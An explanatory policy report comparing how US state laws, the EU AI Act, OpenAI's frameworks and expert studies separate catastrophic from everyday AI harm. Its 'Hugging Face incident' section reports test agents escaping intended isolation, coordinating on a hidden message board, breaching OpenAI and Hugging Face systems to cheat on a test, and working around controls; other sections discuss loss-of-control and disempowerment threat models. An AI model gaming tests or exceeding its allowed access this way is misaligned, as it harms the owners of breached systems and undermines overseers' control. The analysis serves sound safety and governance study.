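A state department must review parts of the law every year, including the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. The review could therefore change which companies the law covers without anyone reconsidering the figures of 50 people and $1 billion in that definition.

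### New York and Illinois

The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined "critical harm" as at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The harm had to involve a CBRN weapon or unsupervised criminal conduct by a model, but it didn't have to come from a single incident. Developers couldn't release a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

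The legislature then replaced this version with one that follows California's closely. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lowers the required number of victims, but it counts only harm from a single incident and drops the ban on releasing dangerous models. If a model acting without supervision killed two people a week in unconnected attacks, the deaths would have met the original threshold within a year but would never meet the current one.

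Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The states differ more in how they check on developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
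| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | Not required by SB 53 | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists the Illinois penalties and phase-in dates. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

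Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer and checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. Such an audit would show whether a company had skipped tests it promised, but not necessarily whether it had promised too few.

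Because the three states share one definition, a developer can use much the same risk assessment in all of them. But they also share the definition's gaps, so the hacker who directs his own attack would be outside it in all three.

### The EU's two tracks

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, separates "high-risk" uses of AI from "systemic risk". The names are confusing because a "high-risk" system may be unable to cause anything like a catastrophe.

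Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for. Its list of high-risk uses includes sorting job applications, assessing students, scoring people's credit and evaluating asylum claims. A company that sells a system for one of these purposes has to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, check its data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Some systems on the list are exempt, such as those that do only a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people.

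These rules mostly concern effects on individuals. They apply to a biased hiring tool no matter how many applicants it rejects. But when the European Commission considers adding a use to the list, it has to weigh how intense the harm is, whether it could affect many people or fall mainly on one group, and how easily it could be reversed. These criteria are closer to Bostrom's separate axes for scope and severity than the American laws are.

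The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

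Developers of such models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A single death can count as a serious incident, as can a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Both tracks can apply to one product. If a software company builds a hiring tool on an OpenAI model, OpenAI has to assess the model's systemic risks and the software company has to meet the high-risk rules for the tool. But the two sets of duties have different starting dates:

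| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the start dates for the high-risk rules in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules for hiring tools were originally due to apply from the day the Commission could start enforcing the rules on systemic risk, but they will now apply 16 months later. Applicants can still rely on older laws against discrimination, but those laws don't require the same checks before a company sells a tool.

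### The Code of Practice and discrimination

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks:

- **CBRN:** a model makes attacks or accidents with these weapons or materials easier or more damaging.
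- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

None of the four requires a minimum number of deaths, so manipulating a large population can qualify because of how many people it reaches, even if nobody is injured.

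Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks. They first list the risks the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using research, information about similar models and reports of past incidents. They then assess whether each risk meets the Act's definition. A risk is more likely to count if it spreads quickly, sets off other harms, grows with the number of users or is hard to reverse.

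The main drafting dispute was whether discrimination belonged on the compulsory list. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third, from March 2025, moved it to a set of additional risks that developers could consider. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act objected that this narrowed the law by making it voluntary to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

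The text of the Act supports them. Its definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and its introductory text lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of general-purpose models.

The best opposing argument is that the same definition requires a risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. If thousands of employers used one frontier model that ranked applicants with foreign names lower, the harm would have enormous reach and spread through many products. But much weaker software has discriminated in the same way, so a developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced models. The high-risk rules would still apply to the hiring tool, though its maker may be unable to correct a bias that comes from the underlying model.

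As a compromise, the final Code requires developers to consider fundamental rights when they search for risks, but doesn't include discrimination among the four risks they must always assess. Whether they assess it depends on how seriously they search and whether the Commission challenges a short list of risks. OpenAI's compliance framework currently addresses only the four compulsory risks.

### OpenAI applies two bars

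In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI uses "systemic risks" for both what California law calls catastrophic risks and what EU law calls systemic risks. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, because that framework describes the company's own approach and can go beyond the law.

OpenAI's compliance document includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident, but it omits the statute's clause about serious injury. In the gas attack with 10 deaths and 45 serious injuries, only the 10 deaths would count toward the company's figures. The omission probably has little legal effect, since OpenAI also says that the framework covers catastrophic risks as California defines them, and it introduces the figures with the word "including". But an employee who relied on the summary could set the threshold too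 high.

OpenAI uses the phrase "severe harm" in both the Preparedness Framework and the compliance document, but with very different figures. The $50 billion cyberattack would be too small to count as severe harm under the framework, yet it would be 50 times the compliance document's economic figure of $1 billion.

The lower figures have hardly changed the capability thresholds. The compliance document's second and third tiers for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks are essentially the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework.

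A capability test can't distinguish an attack that kills 51 people from one that kills 5,000. Legislators can therefore greatly raise or lower the number of deaths a law uses as its threshold without changing when a developer adds safeguards.

Harmful manipulation, the most visible addition to OpenAI's framework, isn't among the incidents listed in SB 53. The EU Code lists it, but without a numerical threshold. The choice of which risks to list has therefore affected OpenAI's framework more than the threshold for deaths has.

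### A separate law for companion chatbots

SB 53 leaves most everyday harm to other statutes. California has laws on subjects including deepfakes, automated decisions and children's online safety, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The state's rules for companion chatbots, for example, work differently from SB 53.

A companion chatbot responds in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. California already regulated these products when the governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The new law replaced the existing rules for minors with much more detailed ones, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

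Operators must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. If they allow children, they must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot and document how they will reduce those risks. They need a plan for conversations about suicide and self-harm. By default, a child can use the chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and it can't send push notifications. It also can't keep a lasting memory of conversations, with some exceptions for users aged 16 or over.

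Adam's Law has no minimum number of victims. Its duties depend on the product and the user's age, and a company of any size can be an operator, whereas SB 53's duties depend on computing power and revenue. Adam's Law also deals with gradual harm. A limit of two hours a day could help a child who is slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot, even if no single reply is dangerous.

California is stricter about this everyday harm than about catastrophes in one respect. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* reports that Adam's Law requires independent child safety audits. SB 53 only requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors. Regulating everyday harms separately therefore doesn't always mean regulating them less strictly.

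Adam's Law protects adults much less, however. They get the new safeguards only if an operator applies them to everyone or can't tell how old a user is. The law also excludes certain chatbots for customer service, research and other purposes. A specialised law can be strict because it covers one kind of product, but everyone outside its scope has to rely on another law.

The classification may also determine which government can make the rules. SB 53 prevents California cities from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. The bill would preserve protections for minors and rules for businesses that use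 AI. States would lose much of their power to regulate catastrophic risk but keep most of their power to regulate everyday harms.

In November, one of the bill's sponsors proposed that state laws with stronger protections should remain in force. By the end of that month, Congress hadn't passed a law overriding state AI rules.

### 200 deaths at once, or 2,000 in a year

Two invented cases show how much the single-incident rule matters. In the first, a terrorist gets expert-level help from a frontier model, releases a nerve agent in a railway station and kills 200 people. In the second, 2,000 people die over a year with no common attack or accident, each after a separate conversation in which a chatbot gave bad medical advice.

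| Rule | 200 deaths in one attack | 2,000 separate deaths in a year |
|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Catastrophic | Not catastrophic |
| New York's original bar | Critical harm | Enough deaths, but no weapon or crime by the model |
| OpenAI's compliance framework | Above its numerical bar | Outside its numerical test |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Below its bar of thousands | Enough deaths, but probably too gradual |
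| EU systemic risk | Covered as a CBRN risk | Possible, as a risk to public health |

OpenAI's safeguards under the Preparedness Framework would still apply to the station attack, because the framework covers chemical weapons as a subject, regardless of how many people an attack kills.

The 2,000 deaths don't meet the state laws' test, both because they didn't result from a single incident and because bad medical advice isn't one of the listed kinds of incident. If a faulty update caused all the deaths on one afternoon, they might count as a single incident, but the risk still wouldn't be "catastrophic". So removing the single-incident rule wouldn't be enough to bring this case under SB 53.

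Under the EU Act, the second case depends on whether the danger is specific to the most advanced models. A developer could point out that older chatbots also gave bad medical advice. A regulator could reply that people trust a more capable model with more serious questions, which increases its reach and the harm a mistake can do.

There are good reasons to treat the station attack separately. Emergency services must respond to it immediately, and investigators can trace 200 deaths to one attack more easily than link 2,000 scattered deaths to a model. Industrial regulators also set special limits for accidents with many deaths, but they limit the risk to each individual as well. None of the three state laws contains a similar individual limit. They leave that protection to other statutes, such as Adam's Law, and to the courts.

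The rule is hardest to apply when one cause produces many separate losses. If an AI agent carried out the ten million voice-cloning frauds without supervision, its conduct would be theft by false pretence, which SB 53 lists. The losses would total $190 billion, or 190 times the $1 billion threshold, but each would be only $19,000. The statute doesn't define "single incident", so the attorney general could argue that the frauds were one incident because one agent followed one plan, and the developer could argue that there were ten million incidents.

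A similar question arose in insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers went to court over whether the two plane crashes were one "occurrence" or two. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, depending on the terms that applied. Counting events would be much harder if one AI agent made ten million phone calls.

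## Can common or small harms become a catastrophe?

Small harms can add up to a catastrophe. The ten million voice-cloning frauds, for example, would total $190 billion. Harms can also interact, weakening banks, governments or public trust until a society can no longer survive a shock it would once have absorbed. Finally, a small incident can be a warning event, meaning that it reveals the ability to cause a much larger one. If people ignore the warning, a catastrophe can follow.

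Small harms can add up to a larger total, or they can interact and make a separate disaster more likely. A warning event only gives people a reason to raise their estimate of how likely a disaster is.

Addition is the easiest mechanism to understand. If bad medical advice from chatbots kills 2,000 people in separate cases, halving the rate of bad advice roughly halves the deaths. People accept this arithmetic but disagree about whether a rule should count the deaths together. The claim that small harms can interact to cause a catastrophe is much more controversial.

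### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or causes a decline from which humanity can't recover. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually wear down society's resilience until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

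| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems that each cause local problems |
| Spread | Through nearly every part of society | Through particular groups of connected institutions |
| Growth | Fast, with nothing to counteract it | Slow, as disruptions amplify one another and recovery gets harder |

Small harms could matter a great deal under the second hypothesis, as an invented example shows. Suppose the yearly chance of a shock of size x or larger is 1/x². A society that collapses only under a shock of 100 or more has a 1-in-10,000 chance of collapsing each year. If fraud, unemployment and distrust lower that threshold to 50, the chance rises to 1 in 2,500, and at a threshold of 10 it is 1 in 100. Collapse is then 100 times as likely, even if these harms haven't killed anyone, so adding up their direct damage would miss most of their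 effect.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust official information, which makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

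The scenario is a thought experiment with a large trigger. Blackouts on three continents would probably meet OpenAI's and California's thresholds even in a healthy society, and OpenAI already tracks the cyber capabilities that could cause them. The scenario mainly shows how everyday harms could make a catastrophe worse and recovery harder. Kasirzadeh also writes that a "modest perturbation" could be enough to start a collapse, but the scenario doesn't show how.

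She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, a local crisis that soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

### Gradual disempowerment

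Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow catastrophe that needs no triggering event. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
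3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that hurt people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others. For example, a company can use its wealth to influence laws.
6. If all the systems drift away from what people want, people could lose the ability to control resources or influence events, and eventually even to feed themselves.

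The second step is the most important. Workers receive about 60 percent of American GDP, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of it, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-powered government to a "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue and so can ignore its citizens more. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up post, reduces the argument to the claim that these systems serve people mostly because people are useful to them.

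The argument about culture is similar. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to disappear with them, which limited its damage. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without human followers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls the link between culture and human productivity a great point.

The early steps can happen without harming anyone. A firm might replace its accountants with a cheaper AI system and lower its prices, while the accountants find better-paid work elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before AI can do everything. They distinguish a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people remain well off but lose influence, from "absolute disempowerment", in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

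Gradual disempowerment could therefore result from everyday benefits as well as everyday harms. A company could record every injury and financial loss its models caused and still miss the disempowerment.

### Would people notice and stop it?

Societies usually react when a technology hurts them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises both theories for including only feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI when they went on strike in 2023. Many workers whom AI might displace are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers. Countries also differ in their social protections. The European Union's might help it absorb job losses, so a loss of influence in one place needn't become global.

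Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They doubt that governments, markets and culture will keep one another in check, because each can also corrupt the others. The tobacco industry, for instance, used its money to influence laws and public attitudes for decades. Some remedies also create a new dependence. If a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, people can buy food but depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Protests might not help either if AI replaces the police and soldiers who could have refused to suppress them.

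Jedlička's examples show that people resist new technology, but not that they succeed. The Luddites didn't stop the power loom. Jedlička doesn't promise a peaceful outcome either, and suggests that conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could be a major disruption. If the objection is right, people are less likely to lose power without resisting, but a good outcome isn't much more likely. But the reply about police and soldiers applies only once AI has replaced most of them. Until then people can still vote, strike and refuse orders, so they may have a long time to change course.

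It would also be hard to prove that AI was responsible. If wages fell, economists might blame AI, foreign trade or a recession, and no single model would have caused the fall. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring whole systems instead, with figures such as AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. These could reveal a loss of human influence without identifying who caused it. A court would still need to know who was responsible before awarding damages, but Kulveit and colleagues also propose taxing AI revenue, which a legislature could do without blaming any particular company.

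The theories are also hard to test. Kasirzadeh accepts that accumulative risk is complex and argues that this is a reason to build better monitoring and simulations. That is a sensible research plan, but it doesn't answer the objection, because she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and which signals would show that a society was approaching one.

Gradual disempowerment is also hard to test. The model predicts that wages will rise before they collapse, so good economic news over the next few years would fit the theory as well as bad news would. Researchers can test some of the individual steps, for example by comparing rentier states with others, but the evidence is mixed. Norway found oil and stayed a democracy, though it also kept taxing its citizens. Estimates of the overall likelihood are personal judgements. Kulveit and colleagues quote one by the researcher Andrew Critch,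 who put the chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control at 50 percent.

### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest recent warning event took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got online, shared information through an improvised message board, and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol.

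The models were cheating on a test. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's data, not trying to do damage. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) already had the right answers by then, but they kept going because they had wrongly concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answers. The break-in didn't improve their scores.

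The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. According to OpenAI, the incident didn't affect its own customers' data. An automatically generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (OECD, 2026), classifies the breach as direct harm to property, which makes it an actual incident in the OECD's terms. None of these accounts describes harm close to 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

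OpenAI nevertheless called it a "warning shot". The agents had worked around technical controls, cooperated without permission and taken dangerous actions that no human had directed. OpenAI also expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon.

The incident is limited evidence about a larger disaster, partly because the tests ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In a later test with ChatGPT's usual settings, the models' tendency to break into surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100. The agents were also looking for test answers, which gave them no reason to attack a power grid. But they could still cause damage by accident. Their activity had already knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services on 4 July, and a similar accident on a hospital's network could hurt patients.

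Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, about six weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access. After the outage in July, security staff fixed the flaws they knew about and allowed testing to resume. The leaders handling the outage didn't know that the board existed or understand why it mattered.

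OpenAI has since tightened its rules. Staff should now pause any activity that sets off the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Outsiders know less about why the company missed the first signs. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. For May and June, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account.

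### Do near misses predict disasters?

Airlines had a similar failure in 1974, when a TWA plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to share lessons from near misses. Pilots send reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if a pilot reports them promptly. An AI company's staff have more to lose by reporting a near miss, because the report could delay a product or be used in a lawsuit. A similar system for AI would need an independent recipient and some protection for people who report.

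The nuclear industry also learned this lesson late. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water but recovered in time. In 1979, a very similar sequence at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania ended in a partial meltdown. The American nuclear regulator now examines serious events at reactors and estimates how likely each one was to lead to core damage. These estimates measure the potential severity of a near miss, which the OECD's labels for AI incidents don't do.

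Minor accidents in general are a much poorer guide than these near misses. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, claimed in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that they could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents. But preventing slips and falls doesn't make a refinery less likely to explode. BP's Texas City refinery had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. A panel that investigated the explosion found that BP had wrongly treated the injury rate as a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

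The near misses in Virginia and Ohio were informative because the later disasters had almost the same causes. By the same reasoning, the number of wrong answers ChatGPT gives is poor evidence about the risk of biological weapons. The Hugging Face incident is much better evidence about the risk of losing control of AI, because a larger incident could begin in the same way.

### How the rules treat slow harms and warnings

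Two common rules can exclude slow harms. OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", and the American state laws count only harm from a single incident.

| Route to catastrophe | OpenAI's criterion | Single-incident rule |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Usually excludes it, because people can respond as cases appear | Excludes it unless one incident causes enough of the losses |
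| Interaction | Could include it as irremediable | Covers at most the final shock |
| Warning event | Doesn't exclude it as evidence about a capability OpenAI already tracks | Too small to count as a catastrophe, though developers may have to report it |

Gradual disempowerment could meet OpenAI's criterion, since those who warn of it believe it would eventually become irreversible. But OpenAI would also need a way to test for it, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm wouldn't cover a population that was comfortable but powerless.

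The single-incident rule is a worse fit for gradual loss of control, which Chin describes as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. A state may therefore never have an incident to which it could apply its law.

It isn't clear whether California's reporting rules would cover an event like the Hugging Face breach. Nobody was injured, so it could probably count only as deception of the developer, and the law exempts tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, so it is debatable whether the exemption applies.

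There are good practical reasons for both rules. People can often observe a slow harm and correct it, as OpenAI did when it changed ChatGPT's replies to users in distress. Developers also need a trigger they can measure. Before release, a tester can check whether a model can find serious software flaws, but no test of a single model can show whether it will help weaken democracy by 2040. If a company had to stop whenever its models might contribute to such a decline, it could justify either stopping or continuing in almost any case.

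But slow harms can be hard to correct. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, which scientists have measured for decades while emissions continued to rise. Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to correct, because the people who needed to act would be losing the power to do so.

Governments are better placed than developers to watch for this kind of change. Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI, along with a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. A national statistics office could publish AI's share of GDP, and legislators could decide in advance what level would trigger a tax or a requirement for human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have strong incentives to get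 around them and countries that adopt them could fall behind those that don't.

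## How consistently can people assign a risk to one class or the other?

People don't agree closely about how severe AI harms are, even when they read the same reports and use the same scale. Classifying a whole type of risk, such as fraud or false information, is harder still, because it can cost one person a little money or do enormous damage to a country. Part of the disagreement is about facts nobody knows yet, such as how likely a biological attack is. The rest arises because most classifications leave basic choices to the reader, such as whether to count losses per event or per year.

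### What 272 experts expected

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times, anonymously, and see the group's answers between rounds. This should clear up misunderstandings and leave only real disagreements. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, researchers ran three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 finished all three.

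The experts rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Each expert rated only familiar subjects, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, each expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity, according to how bad the harm was likely to be over the next five years. An expert might put 60 points on "severe", 30 on "substantial" and 10 on "catastrophic". The experts did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they take cost-effective ones.

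The scale describes ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
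| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Some of the equivalences between types of harm are odd. Election interference is "minor", the same level as a $10,000 loss. The researchers concede that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Two experts could therefore assign the same event different levels if one considers its effect on votes and the other considers the financial loss.

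Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent, and all 24 stayed above 5 percent. The table shows the risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
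|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

These results make it hard to divide risks into two classes by subject. A cutoff of a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would put 18 subjects in the catastrophic class under business as usual but only five with mitigations. A 5 percent cutoff would put all 24 in the catastrophic class.

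The experts gave false information and weapons nearly the same average severity, although developers usually treat wrong answers as an everyday problem. They also put a lot of probability on the middle levels of severity, expecting most subjects to cause moderate harm but giving each some chance of causing a catastrophe. A two-class system can reflect these estimates only if it sorts outcomes rather than whole subjects.

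### What the averages hide

The researchers warn that their percentages are averages of personal beliefs, not frequencies checked against events. An average can also hide disagreement. Ten experts average 12 percent if they all say 12, but also if nine say 3 and one says 93. The experts disagreed most about the extremes, and differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe.

The intervals in the table show only how uncertain the average is, so they don't measure that disagreement. But the interval for false information begins at 8.9 percent, so it isn't clear that this risk belongs among the 18.

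The researchers chose 10 percent as a reference point for comparing risks and say that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. Catastrophic financial loss originally started at $10 billion, but people who tested the survey found this too low, since some risks already cost more than that every year. Before the study began, the researchers raised the figure to $100 billion but left "severe" ending at $10 billion. A $50 billion cyberattack therefore fits neither level, and one expert asked which level to choose for losses in the gap.

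The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some experts nominated themselves, and all rated the severity of risks in their own fields. Earlier research on long-range forecasts found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Forecasting tournaments on AI produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent for a catastrophe by 2030, but one counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed 800 million people. That high threshold explains some of the gap between these estimates and the panel's, and the choice of forecasters may explain more of it.

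Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and could read one another's reasons. One expert raised their scores for competitive dynamics after reading comments that linked the race between developers to severe accidents. Another kept the same estimates for overreliance on AI. But the survey pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, so experts may have left an answer unchanged because they were confident in it or because they wanted to finish quickly.

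The researchers set a test for consensus on who was vulnerable and who was responsible, but not on severity, for which they published the full distribution of answers. The study therefore shows what the panel believed about severity on average, but not that its members agreed. The experts also had different priorities. When they were asked for their three greatest concerns, the most popular answer was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 27 percent chose. Overreliance ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity, so the severity scale may not capture everything that worries people about it.

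### How well do coders agree on incidents?

Past incidents should be easier to rate than future risks, because the harm has already happened. Researchers test this by having two people, called coders, rate the same cases separately. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

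A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents, and each calls 10 catastrophic and 90 everyday. Chance alone would make them agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they actually agree on 88, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. Of the 16 incidents that at least one coder called catastrophic, they would agree on only four. Despite the 88 percent agreement rate, their classifications would be a poor basis for a rule about catastrophes.

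For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read reports of ten incidents, scored each incident for ten types of harm, and chose its risk level under the EU AI Act. In *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged 895 harms that AI products might cause, with three raters for each harm. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a language model's ratings of counselling conversations with those of two experts.

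| What they rated | Who rated it | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of ten real incidents | Two reviewers | 0.31 |
| EU AI Act risk level of the same incidents | Two reviewers | 0.56 |
| Severity of possible harms from AI products | Three raters for each harm | 0.09 |
| Likelihood of the same harms | Three raters for each harm | 0.14 |
| Whether a counselling conversation is harmful | A language model and each expert | 0.33 to 0.39 |

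The first four rows use a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. On a five-level scale, ratings one level apart get a sixteenth of the penalty for ratings at opposite ends. Even with this allowance, 0.31 counts as only "fair" and 0.09 as "slight" under a common guide.

MIT suggests several reasons for the reviewers' disagreement, including incomplete reports, differences in the reviewers' experience and categories that call for judgement. Its result is also imprecise, because all 100 severity scores come from ten incidents. The raters in *Farsight* had a harder task, because the harms were imaginary and they rated only how strongly they agreed that each was "severe", with no dollar figures or injuries to guide them.

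In the counselling test, the model and the experts agreed on 78 to 87 percent of conversations, which *MHSafeEval* presents as strong alignment. But the kappa was low, so much of that agreement could have come from chance. The test also reduced the model's five severity levels to harmful or not harmful, so it doesn't show whether the model can tell a serious case from a disastrous one.

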